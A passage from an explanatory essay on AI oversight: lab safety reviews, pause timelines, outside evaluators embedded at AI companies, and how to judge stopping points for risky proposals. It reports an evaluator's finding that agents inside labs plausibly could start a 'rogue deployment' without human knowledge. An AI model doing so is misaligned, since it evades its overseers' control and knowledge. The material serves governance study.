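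The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI has since described controls on those stages too. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. These are the company's own accounts, and outsiders will be better able to judge how strict the reviews are once they have seen a case that failed one.

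OpenAI was already using some of its stopping points before the proposal. In July the company paused internal access to a long-running model after it behaved in ways that earlier tests had missed, then restored limited access with better monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For likely breaches of critical security boundaries, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 actions in that hour, and 1,200 agents could take 432,000. An hour may be soon enough to interrupt a long attack, but it is far too late to prevent the leak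 of someone's private file. Acts that take seconds and cannot be undone have to be blocked in advance, for example by keeping a training cluster off the internet.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A company that reviews its own safety case can easily be lenient, so Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to involve outsiders. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

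Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The comparison is only partly apt, because bank examiners report to an authority that can order a bank to change its practices, while METR's main power is to publish.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, and in November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) complained that none of the four can read the company's internal messages and that Apollo needs approval to have substantive conversations with many employees. OpenAI replied that no standards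 exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can often approve the individual members of the assessors' teams. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and Transluce will have six weeks, but that none of the assessments will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. He still welcomes the assessments as a first step with credible partners.

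Outside evaluators can find important risks. Between March and June 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. Publishing such a finding puts pressure on a company, but someone other than the evaluator has to decide to stop.

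### Four proposals compared

Suppose a company receives four proposals about the same unreleased frontier model. One team wants to study, without changing the model's weights, how it detects that it is being tested. Another wants to publish an interpretability method that makes training cheaper. Security staff want to run the model as a hacking agent against mock networks, with its safeguards off and no internet connection. The product team wants to release the weights for anyone to download.

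The entries in the table are judgements, and a reviewer who knew more about the company might change several of them.

| Proposal | Condition to restore | Who can restore it | Restoration cost | Effect on trajectory | What can get out | Incentives changed | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private study of internals | Nobody acts on the finding | The team and its managers | Low | Small | What staff remember or pass on | Few, unless the finding clears the model for release | Before anyone uses the finding in training or shares it |
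| Published training method | Only the team knows the method | Nobody | No sum would be enough | Uncertain, possibly large | The method and its code | Rivals have a reason to adopt it | Before publication, after outside specialists have reviewed it |
| Sandboxed cyber test | Outside systems untouched and their data private | System owners, but nobody for copied data | Almost none if contained, weeks of work if not | Small for one test | Agents' actions, private data, ways to draw out abilities | A good result makes release more likely | Any unexplained outside connection halts all runs |
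| Public release of weights | Only the developer has the weights | Nobody, once strangers have copies | No sum would be enough | Large if nothing comparable is public | The weights, with safeguards that users can remove | Rivals may release theirs sooner | Before the upload |

On these entries, the company could approve the private study now, and the cyber test once someone with the power to end it is watching live. It should postpone publishing the method and releasing the weights until it has better evidence, because both become permanent within an afternoon. Either could still be justified later. Karnofsky stresses that open models can have enormous benefits, which the company would have to weigh against the harm.

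The private study would deserve a worse grade if managers were waiting for its result before deciding whether to launch. If the team used its findings to adjust the model's training, the reviewer should assess the proposal as a training project.

How to handle the published method depends mostly on how soon others would find it. If nobody else is close, the company could share it with a few named groups first. After the H3 case, the specialists reviewing the method should include people who build other kinds of model.

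An internet connection would change almost every entry for the cyber test, because strangers would then bear part of the risk and might have to repair the damage. A plan to reuse the test environment for training would also change almost every entry. If the machines can't reach outside networks and the testers wipe them afterwards, the test could be as easy to undo as the private study, except for what the testers learn about drawing out the model's abilities.

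Releasing the weights would have little effect if several public models could already do the same things, although the release would be just as permanent. Hosting the model first would give the company some evidence about misuse while it can still switch the service off. If the worst outcome is very harmful, the break-even probabilities are so low that a few months of hosting without signs of misuse would not settle the question.

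### Where classifications go wrong

A proposal's label can mislead a reviewer. For example, OpenAI lists Goodfire among its independent assessors, but Goodfire's researchers will monitor and debug training runs, and their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own staff, who will use them to improve the models. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work. It may be valuable, but a reviewer should classify it as help with training. Labels can mislead in the other direction too. Neri, Honegger and Cordier argue in *Climate interventions* that people often mistake research on cooling the planet for a decision to do it, which can hold up studies of the risks. A reviewer can cross out words such as "research", "safety" and "assessment" in the application and see whether the remaining text explains who will do what.

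Approving one step at a time can also let small extensions add up to a large change. Suppose a funder lets each outdoor experiment release at most twice as much material as the last. Every application looks like a modest extension, but after ten doublings, a release that began at one kilogram has reached about a tonne. In mirror biology, each new molecule may be harmless and useful but still bring researchers closer to making a mirror cell. A reviewer has reason to look at the whole series when applicants compare their plan only with the last approved project, or ask for money for one stage while describing the next. The reviewer can then limit the total and specify in advance which step will need a new decision.

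Physical effects get too much attention because they are the easiest to measure. ARIA's 24-hour rule works well for particles and seawater, but experiments also produce data, all of which ARIA requires its teams to make public. Gur wanted the Arctic project to set a good precedent for later outdoor experiments, and a precedent can last after the physical effects have ended. *Debates on Governing Research*, from the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering, lists further effects that opponents fear, including weaker political will to cut emissions and a growing sense that deployment is inevitable. An impact assessment that covers only effects measured in units such as kilograms or degrees has probably left out what people will learn, expect or copy.

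The most serious mistake is relying on a stopping point that nobody has the authority to enforce. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI's proposal for shared capability thresholds leaves open how anyone would enforce them and what governments might do. Thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. However, that body's members would be judging one another.

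Stopping rules that can't be enforced often don't say who must act, as in "work will be paused if serious concerns arise". An enforceable version might read: "If an agent reaches any address outside the test network, the duty security officer ends all runs within five minutes, and only the outside evaluator can approve a restart." A reviewer can then ask whether the officer controls the machines, whether managers could overrule or dismiss the officer, and whether the evaluator has agreed to the job. A rehearsal before the first real run would show whether five minutes is realistic.
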